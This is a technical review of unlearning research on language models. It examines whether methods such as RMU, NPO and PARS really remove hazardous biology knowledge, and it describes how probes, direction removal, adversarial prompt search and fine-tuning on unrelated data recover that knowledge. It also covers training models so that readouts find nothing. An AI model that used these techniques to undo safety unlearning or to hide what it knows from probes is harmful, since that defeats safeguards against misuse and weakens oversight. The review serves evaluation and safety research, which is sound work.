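Most unlearned models don't seem to rely on refusal. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. The LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a search for such a direction in models unlearned on WMDP-Bio with six methods, including RMU and NPO. Only the model unlearned with a variant of RMU had a clean refusal direction, and removing it cut that model's refusal rate from 98% to zero. A readout that works on refusal-trained models may therefore fail on unlearned ones for reasons unrelated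 to how much they know.

### Linear probes after RMU and ELM

The logit lens is untrained, so a null result after RMU could mean only that the output matrix no longer suits the activations, whereas a trained probe can adapt to them. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on every layer of three models: the original Zephyr-7B, one unlearned with RMU, and one unlearned with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). Judged by their output, both unlearned models scored about 30% on WMDP-Bio, against 66.5% for the original.

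Like Li and colleagues before them, Jang and colleagues recovered nothing meaningful from the RMU model. Their results for the ELM model depended on the prompt. When they put irrelevant filler text before each question, the probes found the answers, but the accuracy of the model's own output also rose, to 57.3%. ELM versions of three other models also improved, to between 47% and 59%. The filler contained no biology, so the knowledge must have already been in the weights. Probes on the RMU model still found nothing when the filler was added.

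On the same prompts, the probes found nothing in the ELM model that was missing from its output. Output and activations changed together, which suggests that ELM prevents the model from retrieving the answer to ordinary questions, rather than blocking the answer after retrieval. Using different prompts helped, but a more sensitive readout on the ordinary questions might not have.

Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods but used probes on only two. For the other six, they relied on the model's answers and its scores for the four answer letters. Rewording the questions did not raise accuracy much for any of the six, but four methods also damaged general abilities, so part of their apparent robustness could come from that broader damage.

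The RMU model's measured accuracy also depends heavily on which questions a tester counts. Its first token was one of the four letters for only 37% of the questions, and it got 39% of those right. On the rest, the highest-scoring of the four letters was right 25% of the time, which is chance. Jang and colleagues take the 39% as support for the idea that RMU suppresses knowledge at the output. Another possible explanation is that RMU's noise doesn't affect some of the less alarming questions, so the model answers these more coherently and more accurately. The 25% is evidence against the idea that the model knows the answer and merely fails to write a letter, since the highest-scoring letter should then have been right more often than chance.

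### A trained decoder on three benchmarks

Reisizadeh and colleagues ran their trained decoder, which writes out the answer in words, on every layer of models unlearned on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Material to forget | Model | Unlearning methods | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 400 questions and answers about 20 invented authors | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Whether the answer implies the correct one |
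| MUSE-News | BBC news: 100 articles and 100 questions | LLaMA2-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Overlap with the correct words |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biology, with the options removed | Zephyr-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Grade from a language model |

RMU is the only one of these methods that trains directly on activations. For TOFU and MUSE-News, the original model was first fine-tuned on the material, so the experimenters knew exactly what it had been trained on. For WMDP-Bio, the 80/20 split of the forget set gives about 1,018 questions for training the decoder and 255 for testing it.

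On TOFU, the decoder recovered more from the hidden layers than appeared in the output for almost all the methods. On MUSE-News, it recovered substantial passages of the articles word for word from several layers. From the final layers, it also produced better answers to questions about the articles than the output did. On WMDP-Bio, the outputs of the models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO scored near the bottom of the grading scale, but the decoder still recovered substantial content from their activations. The paper plots these results by layer but doesn't tabulate them.

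The trained decoder recovered more from the RMU model than from the other unlearned models, even though linear probes found nothing in RMU's layers. RMU also looked better than its competitors on the ordinary multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, with 31.2% accuracy against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that linear probes can miss knowledge that a model retains, and call their decoder a strictly stronger test.

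The decoder and the probe are both linear, since each multiplies the activations by a matrix, but they test different things. The probe has to predict the correct answer letter, while the decoder outputs several words, so the decoder could recover facts that RMU has disconnected from their answer letters. It could also earn partial credit for plausible biology, even if the model retained none of the relevant knowledge.

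The unlearned models' outputs also revealed more of the targeted knowledge than the paper's summary suggests. On TOFU, the original model scored only 26.7 out of 100, and the models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and RMU still scored between 15.6 and 18.6. On questions about the news articles, the original scored 63.7 and the unlearned models scored between 38.7 and 53.4. The contrast between outputs and activations is much clearer for word-for-word recall of the articles, where NPO, SURE and SAM cut the output score from 56.3 to almost zero.

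Sampling more answers reveals still more. *Leak@k*, by an overlapping group, introduced a measure of how likely forgotten material is to reappear when a model answers the same question $k$ times with random sampling. On TOFU with 64 attempts, Reisizadeh and colleagues measured 75.9 for NPO, 96.7 for RMU and 84.3 for the original model. The RMU model scored higher than the original even though unlearning can't have taught it anything new about TOFU's fictional authors, so some of the hits are probably lucky guesses.

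A similar problem affects the paper's relearning test. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on part of the forget set, the NPO model's score for word-for-word recall of the news articles rose from 0.3 to 41.5. But the scores of the GradDiff and SimNPO models rose to 73.2 and 78.9, well above the original model's 56.3. The fine-tuning must have taught these two models some of the text, so their recovery doesn't show how much they had kept after unlearning.

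### A direction that the output ignores

For their theorem that the output can ignore a direction $v$ that still carries the answer, Reisizadeh and colleagues split the activations $R$ at the last layer into parts:

$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi$$

Here $r_0$ is the average activation vector, $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $\mu_S$ is how far the answer $S$ moves the activations along that direction. The other two terms are noise: $\zeta$ is variation along $v$ with variance $\tau^2$, and $\xi$ is everything in other directions. Let $Z$ be the next token, $C$ the text the model has read so far, and $\varepsilon$, as before, the largest deviation of $W_U v$ from a constant. If $\zeta$ is normally distributed and the noise doesn't depend on the text or the answer, then

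$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The entropy power $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely $\mu_S$ is spread, and equals its variance if $\mu_S$ is normally distributed. The first bound grows as the signal gets stronger relative to the noise, and the second shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. If $\mu_S$ is normally distributed with three times the variance of the noise, the activations contain at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 4 = 1$ bit of information about the answer, but the output contains none if $\varepsilon = 0$.

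The proof of the first bound uses only the position along $v$, which is signal plus noise and can't contain more information than all of $R$. For the second bound, replacing one answer with another changes every token score by the same constant, which softmax cancels, plus at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance moved along $v$.

The two bounds don't match, because only the second takes the text $C$ as given. A model's activations are a fixed function of the text it has read. Once that text is given, neither the activations nor the output adds information about the answer, so $I(S;Z \mid C)$ is zero for every such model, including the original before unlearning. The theorem is easy to repair, because the same proof gives the same upper bound on $I(S;Z)$, without conditioning on $C$, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the answer.

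The more serious limitation is that all the information about the answer has to lie along $v$, whereas a real model probably spreads it over many directions. An output matrix with 4,096 independent columns can be completely insensitive to at most one direction, so hiding a spread-out answer would require the matrix to be nearly insensitive to many.

The experiments also don't establish Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that current unlearning methods hide knowledge mainly by making the output matrix insensitive to it. When a decoder finds an answer at layer 28 that the model doesn't output, the remaining layers may have overwritten the answer before it reached the output matrix. To distinguish these explanations, one would train a decoder on the last layer, find the direction it relies on, and measure $\varepsilon$ for that direction. The conclusion is especially doubtful for RMU, which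 fine-tunes a few early layers and leaves the output matrix unchanged. RMU could hide knowledge this way only by moving the answer into a direction that the matrix was already insensitive to.

### The missing control

For the decoder experiments, Reisizadeh and colleagues list only original models and unlearned versions of them. Without comparing these to a model that was never taught the material, we can't tell how much of the decoder's score comes from the model and how much from the decoder's own training.

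Training the decoder could contribute a lot to the answers it produces. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so if the split is random, nearly every author in the test questions also appears in the training questions. A decoder could learn an author's name, country or genre from the training answers and reuse it on the test questions. On WMDP-Bio, it could learn the field's vocabulary in the same way.

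Knowledge from pretraining may explain the correct answer in the paper's main example. A MUSE-News question asks in what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, and the correct answer is 2005. The NPO model answered 2004, but the decoder produced 2005 from the model's layer 28. The paper presents this as a forgotten fact that survived inside the model. But John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, which newspapers covered widely at the time. LLaMA2-7B could have learned that date in pretraining, so a decoder could have recovered it even from a model never trained on the news article in the forget set.

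The decoder's scores don't by themselves show that unlearned models retain what they were supposed to forget. Comparing methods helps only a little. The decoder training and the questions were the same for all four versions of Zephyr, so the decoder's own knowledge can't fully explain why RMU scored higher than NPO. But NPO may have damaged the activations so badly that the decoder could recover less from them than from those of a model that never had the knowledge. RMU still very probably leaves hazardous knowledge in the model, because fine-tuning on five examples brought nearly all of it back in experiments by Łucki and colleagues, which is much better evidence than the decoder's scores.

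The control would take little compute for TOFU and MUSE-News, where one could fine-tune the same starting model on the retain set alone and train the same decoder on the resulting model. For WMDP-Bio, one could use the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues and their unfiltered counterpart. Berta and Cerquitelli point out in *Eraserhead at SVELA* that existing evaluations of unlearning often depend on compute-intensive retraining for such a baseline. SVELA, the benchmark they worked on, includes this comparison by testing whether a model retains a fact, has forgotten it or never learned it.

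Even without another model, the early layers offer a rough check on how much of a decoder's success comes from its own training. RMU changes only layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr, so the activations before layer 5 are identical to the original model's. Models seem to do most of their factual recall in later layers, so a decoder trained on these early activations can use little beyond the wording of the question and what it learned from the training answers. If it scored nearly as well there as in the later layers, most of its success would come from its own training.

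## Null results on unlearned models that later proved wrong

### The WMDP probe experiment

Probing of RMU models is the clearest case of a null result on models that still had the knowledge. To check whether unlearned models knew the answers and merely refused to give them, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the rest. At every layer of RMU models of different sizes, the probes scored only slightly above chance. They concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially" but changes the model so much that it can't recall the information.

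Early versions of the paper describe a different method, CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), which pushed activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice. Li and colleagues later found that the direction made no difference, and that CUT worked because it made the activations larger. RMU is a simpler version that pushes them towards a random vector of the same size. The abstract still refers to CUT, but the probe experiment used RMU. Its text and figure caption both name RMU, and the figure lacks the note that marks two others as results from the initial release. Results from the probes of Jang and colleagues and from the logit lens also showed almost nothing after RMU, so the measurement is reliable and the mistake was in the conclusion drawn from it.

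Li and colleagues write that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget set, the model's WMDP score recovered. They considered resistance to fine-tuning outside the method's purpose, because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before it deploys a model.

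### How RMU changes the activations

Let $h(t)$ be the vector that leaves layer $\ell$ of the original model for a token $t$, and $h'(t)$ the corresponding vector in the model being unlearned. RMU's two loss terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t}\lVert h'(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t}\lVert h'(t) - h(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

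where $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the numbers of tokens in a hazardous and a harmless text. The vector $u$ has length 1 and a random direction, which Li and colleagues draw once and keep throughout training, and $c$ sets the length of the target. The first term pulls every hazardous token towards the same point, and the second keeps harmless tokens where they were. For Zephyr-7B, $\ell$ is 7, $c$ is 6.5 and the retain term has a weight of 1,200. Training changes only layers 5 to 7, and within them only the feed-forward parts, which are the ones that work like a lookup table.

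If training reduced the forget loss to zero, layer 7 would output the same vector, $c\,u$, for every hazardous token. The later layers would then receive the same input whichever hazardous question the user asked, so they couldn't compute the answer, and no readout of their activations could recover it. But their weights would be the same as before unlearning.

Real RMU models come fairly close to this. Łucki and colleagues compared the vectors of different tokens within one question about microbes. At layer 7, the vectors were distinct before the word "virulence". From its first piece, "vir", onwards, nearly all pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8. The original model showed no such pattern. Łucki and colleagues compare this to a step function, because once a dangerous word has appeared, the noise continues for the rest of the text. A probe that reads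 the last token before the answer will therefore nearly always read a noisy vector.

Even a harmless question can trigger the noise in an RMU model. When Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU version of Zephyr how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer", and soon produced gibberish. They suspect a feedback loop in which each mildly dangerous word in the answer triggers more noise.

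The added vector is much the same for every question, so "noise" is a slightly misleading name for it. It also doesn't have to be random. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), an RMU variant that used a vector representing truthfulness as its target still unlearned WMDP, and the resulting models also did better on a test of truthfulness.

The similarity figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the question gets through. Treat each vector as a shared part $s$ plus a part $r$ that is specific to the token, and assume that the specific parts are equally long and at right angles to $s$ and to each other. The cosine similarity between two tokens is then

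$$\cos = \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2}$$

At a similarity of 0.8, a fifth of each vector's squared length is still specific to its token, so RMU has obscured the information about the question without removing it.

### Why the probe found nothing

A shared vector can't by itself defeat a linear probe. If unlearning adds the same $s$ to every activation, the probe's scores become

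$$W(h + s) + b = Wh + (b + Ws)$$

and training can cancel the change by choosing a different constant $b$. If the answers had been present in linear form underneath the noise, the probe should have found them. It failed because the model had not retrieved them.

In the original Zephyr-7B, the logit lens can first read correct answers at layer 19, well after the layers that RMU edits. At layer 7, it can read little in either model. The layers in between must match the question against stored facts and add what they find to the residual stream. Each layer first rescales its input to a standard size, so a large shared vector shrinks the part that identifies the question. The stored patterns no longer match, and the layers add nothing useful. This fits the explanation of Li and colleagues, who found that later layers process activations poorly when an earlier layer has enlarged them.

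The facts can stay in the weights even when retrieval fails. RMU leaves 29 of Zephyr's 32 layers unchanged, including all the layers in which answers normally become readable. The probe can't make up for the failed retrieval, because it is trained on only half of the questions and contains no other biological knowledge. It would score near chance even if the later layers held all of the facts.

The noise also made an automated search fail. Li and colleagues searched for text that, when added to a prompt, would make a model give a hazardous answer. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, a larger open model, but failed on the RMU version after 2,500. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to RMU and found text that raised the accuracy of the RMU version of Zephyr on WMDP-Bio from 29.9% to 53.9%. They warn that noise in the residual stream hampers the standard search,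 so its failure can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

### Removing the noise

If RMU works by masking the question with a shared vector, removing that vector should restore the answers without any training. To test this, Łucki and colleagues measured the average difference at each layer between the original and RMU models' activations on hazardous questions. They then removed that direction from the activations while the RMU model ran. With its weights unchanged, the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original. Removing the direction at layers 5 to 7 alone was enough. On cybersecurity questions in Zephyr's chat format, accuracy rose from 28.9% to 41.9%, compared with 41.8% for the original.

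The original model could not have supplied the answers through these directions, because Łucki and colleagues used the same few directions for all 1,273 questions, and a fixed direction can't indicate that the answer is B to one question and D to the next. They also estimated the directions from the RMU model alone, using its activations on harmless text for comparison, and still reached 54.6%.

Swapping in whole activations is more open to this objection. *Representational Inertia* (2026) describes replacing an unlearned model's activations at one layer with the original model's and letting the unlearned model finish the computation. On 100 WMDP-Bio questions, the RMU model's accuracy rose to the original's level when the swap was at layer 6, with two of the three edited layers still to run. The paper cautions that the original may have supplied the knowledge. That seems unlikely so early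 in the model, where the activations mostly represent the question. After the last edited layer, however, a full swap is bound to restore the original's score, because the two models have the same weights from there on.

Łucki and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier one by Arditi and Chughtai, who removed a single direction from all layers and reached 54.2% accuracy. This recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost to RMU, so most of RMU's effect comes from filling the residual stream with noise. The other 30% could be knowledge that RMU removed, or noise that a single direction doesn't capture.

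In August 2026, a replication with an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct recovered somewhat less. Removing one direction raised WMDP-Bio accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9%, 57% of the way back to the original model's 73.2%. Removing random directions had no significant effect, and MMLU accuracy stayed flat.

The replication also covered the RMU variant with a clean refusal direction. Removing that direction recovered no knowledge, and the confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 percentage points, but removing the noise direction from the same model raised its accuracy from 34.3% to 57.9%. The null result therefore ruled out only refusal as the cause of the low accuracy.

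### Fine-tuning on other facts

Fine-tuning a model on the facts it was meant to unlearn is a poor test of whether it still has them, because the fine-tuning may teach them again. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use facts that don't help in guessing one another and split them at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$. They unlearn both sets, fine-tune the model on $T$, and test it on $V$. If the weights no longer hold $V$, fine-tuning on $T$ can't bring it back. But if unlearning has trained the model to suppress a whole class of facts, fine-tuning it to output some of them should restore the rest.

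They define removal strictly. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer only if the final weights would have been no different, apart from chance variation in training, had the other year been correct. In terms of mutual information,

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $\theta$ is the weights before unlearning, $U$ is the unlearning procedure and $Y$ is the correct answer. High accuracy on $V$ after fine-tuning on $T$ shows that this quantity is above zero.

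Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts that it had learned in pretraining: the years of major 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without questions that rely on the same information. Each run used 628 questions for $T$ and 157 for $V$. They tested RMU, gradient difference (which trains the model to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set) and training on wrong answers. Their measure was

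$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after fine-tuning on } T}$$

Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the original model, so practice with the question format can't explain a high rate. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods when unlearning left the model's other abilities mostly intact. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

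The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates the recovery because it doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 65%, random guessing would score 25%, which is already a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% would correspond to a score of 57%, about 80% of the way from chance to the original score.

Two controls make this test more convincing than the probe experiment. To check that it detects hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the first half must still have held the facts. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on $T$ brought it back to 83%. To check that the test doesn't create knowledge, they fine-tuned a model that had never been trained on the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2%. Li and colleagues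 describe no similar test of their probes on a model known to contain hidden knowledge.

When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the whole model on random birthdays and then unlearned them, the test's recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. They suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored more shallowly and are easier to remove. Benchmarks like TOFU, which rely on these facts, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

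A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could pass their test by hiding each fact in a different part of the model, because learning to reveal one fact wouldn't help the model reveal another.

### Could the fine-tuning have taught the answers?

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that tests based on fine-tuning can put new information into a model, so that it looks as if it never forgot. It recommends adding as little information as possible during evaluation. A key assumption in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) is that the fine-tuning data doesn't directly reveal the test answers.

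With WMDP, this assumption can fail even when no two questions share a fact. For example, a model could learn from 628 practice questions to pick the longest option. Some of the recovery that Deeb and Roger measured on WMDP may come from such cues. But picking the longest option doesn't help with questions about the dates of historical events, where all the options are years of equal length, and the recovery rate was just as high on those questions.

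Fine-tuning on unrelated material avoids teaching the model the hazardous knowledge being tested. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that retraining on harmless data undoes RMU, and Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from the retain set fully restored the hazardous knowledge in models unlearned with RMU, NPO and DPO. The August 2026 replication used the material furthest from biology, a collection of school-level maths word problems called GSM8K. Fine-tuning on it raised the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 28.1% to 69.5%. GSM8K contains no virology and no multiple-choice options, so the model must already have had nearly all of the knowledge it used to reach the higher score.

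The replication treats one of its results as confounded. A model unlearned with gradient difference improved from 26.4% to 54.1% on WMDP-Bio after the maths training, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had evidently damaged the whole model, and fine-tuning repaired it, so the result can't show how the method hides hazardous knowledge in particular. It is still good evidence that the weights held the knowledge, because maths problems can't teach virology, even to a damaged model.

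Fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set is often enough to recover much of the rest. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five unlearning methods, including RMU, on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Fine-tuning on 10% or 30% of the forget set substantially restored the model's accuracy on the remainder.

### Has some of the knowledge gone?

RMU may still remove some knowledge. The neurons in layers 5 to 7 that used to respond to hazardous text may now produce the shared vector instead, in which case whatever they contributed before would be lost. The incomplete recovery from removing one direction fits this idea. So does a result in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, where hazardous text was harder to extract from an RMU model than from the original model or from models unlearned with NPO. But text can be hard to extract for other reasons, such as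 persistent noise.

The best evidence that some knowledge is gone comes from reading what the models write. The August 2026 replication counted a regained answer as sound only if the model's written reasoning supported it. Of the sampled answers, 40% from the RMU model and 47% from the RMU variant met this standard. For the RMU model, 23% of regained answers came with text that didn't support the chosen letter, and 37% came with reasoning that was incoherent or contradicted that choice.

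Some of these failures have little to do with missing facts. Among questions that the RMU model had answered correctly all along, the share with contradictory or incoherent reasoning was also 37%, against about 7% for the original Llama. The model still writes badly after the intervention, even about things it evidently knows. Lucky guesses also contribute. If a model scored 53.9% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest, a bit over a quarter of its correct answers would be guesses. The samples were small, so the percentages are rough, but they are a good reason not to treat a jump in multiple-choice accuracy as an equal gain in usable knowledge.

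Little of the accuracy loss on the multiple-choice test remains unexplained. Łucki and colleagues recovered all of the lost accuracy for Zephyr by removing a separate direction at each layer, which suggests that the loss remaining after removing a single direction is mostly leftover noise. For Llama, the maths training left the RMU model 3.7 percentage points below the original on WMDP-Bio. The same training lowered its MMLU score by 3.3 points, so a general loss of ability from fine-tuning could account for nearly all of the shortfall. RMU may have erased a few facts, or weakened the model's ability to explain them, but most of the knowledge the probes did not detect was still in the weights.

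## Models trained so that a readout finds nothing

RMU does not train models against a probe, yet probes still missed most of the knowledge left in the weights of RMU models. Other methods explicitly train the model to make a readout fail. A null result on such a model is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the training aims to produce that result either way. Suppose a probe finds nothing in 95% of models that lack the knowledge and in 30% of models that only suppress it. A null result is then about three times as likely in a model that lacks the knowledge as in one that suppresses it. If training against the probe raises the 30% to 95%, a null result no longer favours either explanation.

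### Linear concept erasure

The clearest example is a method that makes linear probes fail by construction. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive a way to edit a model's activations so that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. Let $h$ be the activations and $y$ the label to hide, such as the correct letter. They prove that linear classifiers are reduced to guessing exactly when the average activation is the same for every label:

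$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid y = i] = \mathbb{E}[h] \quad \text{for every } i$$

"Beat" here means having a lower expected loss, for any convex loss, including the log loss researchers normally use to train probes. Half of the proof is short. A linear classifier's average score on questions with answer A equals its score at their average activation. Under a convex loss, variation in scores around their average can never lower the expected loss. So if the average activation is the same for every answer, the classifier can do no better than if every question had that activation, in which case it could only guess.

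The LEACE edit makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

$$r(h) = h - M^{+} P M\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h])$$

The matrix $M$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the directions in which the average activation differs between labels, and $M^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With four answer letters, the edit removes at most three of 4,096 directions.

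A nonlinear classifier may still find the answer. In an invented example, each activation consists of two numbers. The first gives the answer directly. The second is far from zero for "yes" and close to zero for "no", and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

| Answer | Activation | After LEACE | Second number squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | 9 |
| Yes | (1, −3) | (0, −3) | 9 |
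| No | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| No | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 |

After the edit, the activations for the "yes" questions and for the "no" questions both average (0, 0), so a linear probe trained with log loss gives every question a 50% chance of "yes". A classifier that squares the second number gets all four questions right. A linear cut-off that answers "yes" only when the second number is above 2 gets three right. The theorem doesn't rule out the cut-off's result, because it covers convex losses and not accuracy.

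LEACE removes information that models use. When Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. But LEACE changes only the activations and leaves the weights as they were. If a developer used it to hide answers about pathogens, anyone with the weights could run the model without the edit.

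*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a probe scores at chance on the data used to fit LEACE, this is no evidence about new data, because LEACE guarantees chance performance on the data it was fitted to. The paper also shows that a label can stay readable within subgroups. After LEACE was used to hide whether patients in chest X-rays had a chest tube, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The same could happen with WMDP-Bio if the direction that indicates answer A in virology questions indicated answer B in questions about bacteria. A linear probe trained on both subjects could then miss what separate probes would find.

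Protecting against nonlinear classifiers is much harder. The method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) could hide gender from one type of nonlinear classifier, but other types still recovered it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that later methods also left erased information recoverable, and proposed one meant to stop nonlinear classifiers in general. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can stop them all while preserving everything else, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could hold the label in encrypted form.

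### Training a network against its own adversary

Adversarial training trains a network against a readout, whereas LEACE computes its edit directly. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while training a second network, the adversary, to predict the race of each tweet's author from the first network's activations. They penalised the first network whenever the adversary did well. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

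They then froze the first network and trained a new classifier on its activations. It had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data, but it scored 56.0%, and 59.7% on new tweets. This is probably because the activations changed throughout the adversary's training but stayed fixed for the new classifier. Adversarial training did remove some of the information, since a classifier scored 64.5% on a network trained without an adversary. Using larger adversaries, or several at once, removed more of the information but never all of it.

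Patil and colleagues trained edits against the logit lens in their work on deleting single facts. Their attack collects the most probable tokens at several layers, so one defence pushes the deleted answer out of those top tokens, and another makes the lens's predictions as close to uniform as possible. They also tried a second logit-lens attack, which collects the tokens whose probability changes most from one layer to the next. These are the success rates on GPT-J with 20 candidates per question:

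| Edit | Most probable tokens | Largest changes between layers | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence against the lens | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Answer pushed out of the top tokens | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| Predictions made uniform | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |

Pushing the answer out of the top tokens worked well against the attack it was designed for but only half as well against a similar one. Making the predictions uniform stopped both attacks, so a defence can generalise to similar readouts. Neither defence helped much when the questions were reworded. The model with uniform predictions still produced more than a quarter of the deleted answers, even though the logit lens had recovered almost none of them.

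### PARS

Reisizadeh and colleagues apply adversarial training to unlearning in PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression), which they designed after their trained decoder recovered material from other unlearned models. PARS has an inner and an outer problem. The inner problem trains a decoder on each of several layers to predict the forget-set text as well as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_p(\theta, \phi) = \sum_{\ell \in L_p} \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_t \log P_{\phi^{(\ell)}}\big(x_t \mid h_\ell(x_{<t})\big)\Big], \qquad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi \mathcal{L}_p(\theta, \phi)$$

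Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L_p$ is the set of chosen layers, $\phi^{(\ell)}$ is the decoder for layer $\ell$, and $x$ is a text from the forget set. The outer problem changes the model so that even the best decoders do badly:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

The minus sign rewards the model for a high decoder loss, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that reward. PARS uses the same forget loss as NPO, so it is essentially NPO with a penalty for readable activations. The penalty added about two hours of training on each benchmark.

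Comparing PARS with NPO therefore roughly measures the penalty's effect. The table also includes SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. Each pair of numbers gives the score before and after 75 steps of fine-tuning on part of the forget set, and lower scores are better.

| Measure | Original | NPO | SAM | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-News, verbatim recall | 56.3 | 0.3 → 41.5 | 0.0 → 41.3 | 0.9 → 26.8 |
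| MUSE-News, knowledge recall | 63.7 | 41.3 → 50.1 | 42.3 → 50.1 | 40.1 → 45.3 |
| TOFU, entailment score | 26.7 | 18.6 → 20.4 | – | 13.0 → 20.4 |

On MUSE-News, PARS resisted relearning better than every other method in the comparison. After relearning, its verbatim recall was 35% lower than SAM's and its knowledge recall was 10% lower. It kept as much of the retain-set knowledge as NPO did. The paper's text has 61% and 19% for the reductions relative to SAM, but those figures don't match the scores in its table.

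On TOFU, PARS began 5.6 points below NPO, but this advantage disappeared and both models finished at 20.4. If the penalty had removed facts that NPO left in the weights, PARS would probably have stayed below NPO.

Some of the rise after relearning could come from the fine-tuning itself. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tune for 75 steps with eight examples each, for a total of 600 examples, which is more than the 400 questions in the whole forget set. They then test on that set, including the examples they used for fine-tuning.

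*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a control that the PARS experiments lack, a model that never saw the material. It uses a smaller TOFU forget set and a different leakage score, which runs from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on forget-set data raised the control's score from 0.069 to 0.096, the NPO model's from 0.181 to 0.292 and the RMU model's from 0.150 to 0.485. Most of the unlearned models' rise in this test therefore came from something they had kept. This makes it more likely that PARS's rebound also reflects surviving knowledge, though the two experiments may have used different amounts of fine-tuning.

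The PARS model also doesn't behave like one that was never trained on the material. Min-K%++, a test of whether a text was in a model's training data, measures how many standard deviations each token's log probability is above or below the average for that position, then averages the lowest 40% of these scores. On TOFU, the original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better forgetting, but a model never trained on TOFU's invented authors would score only somewhat lower than the original, not a hundred standard deviations lower. The extreme score suggests that PARS learned to recognise the material and suppress it.

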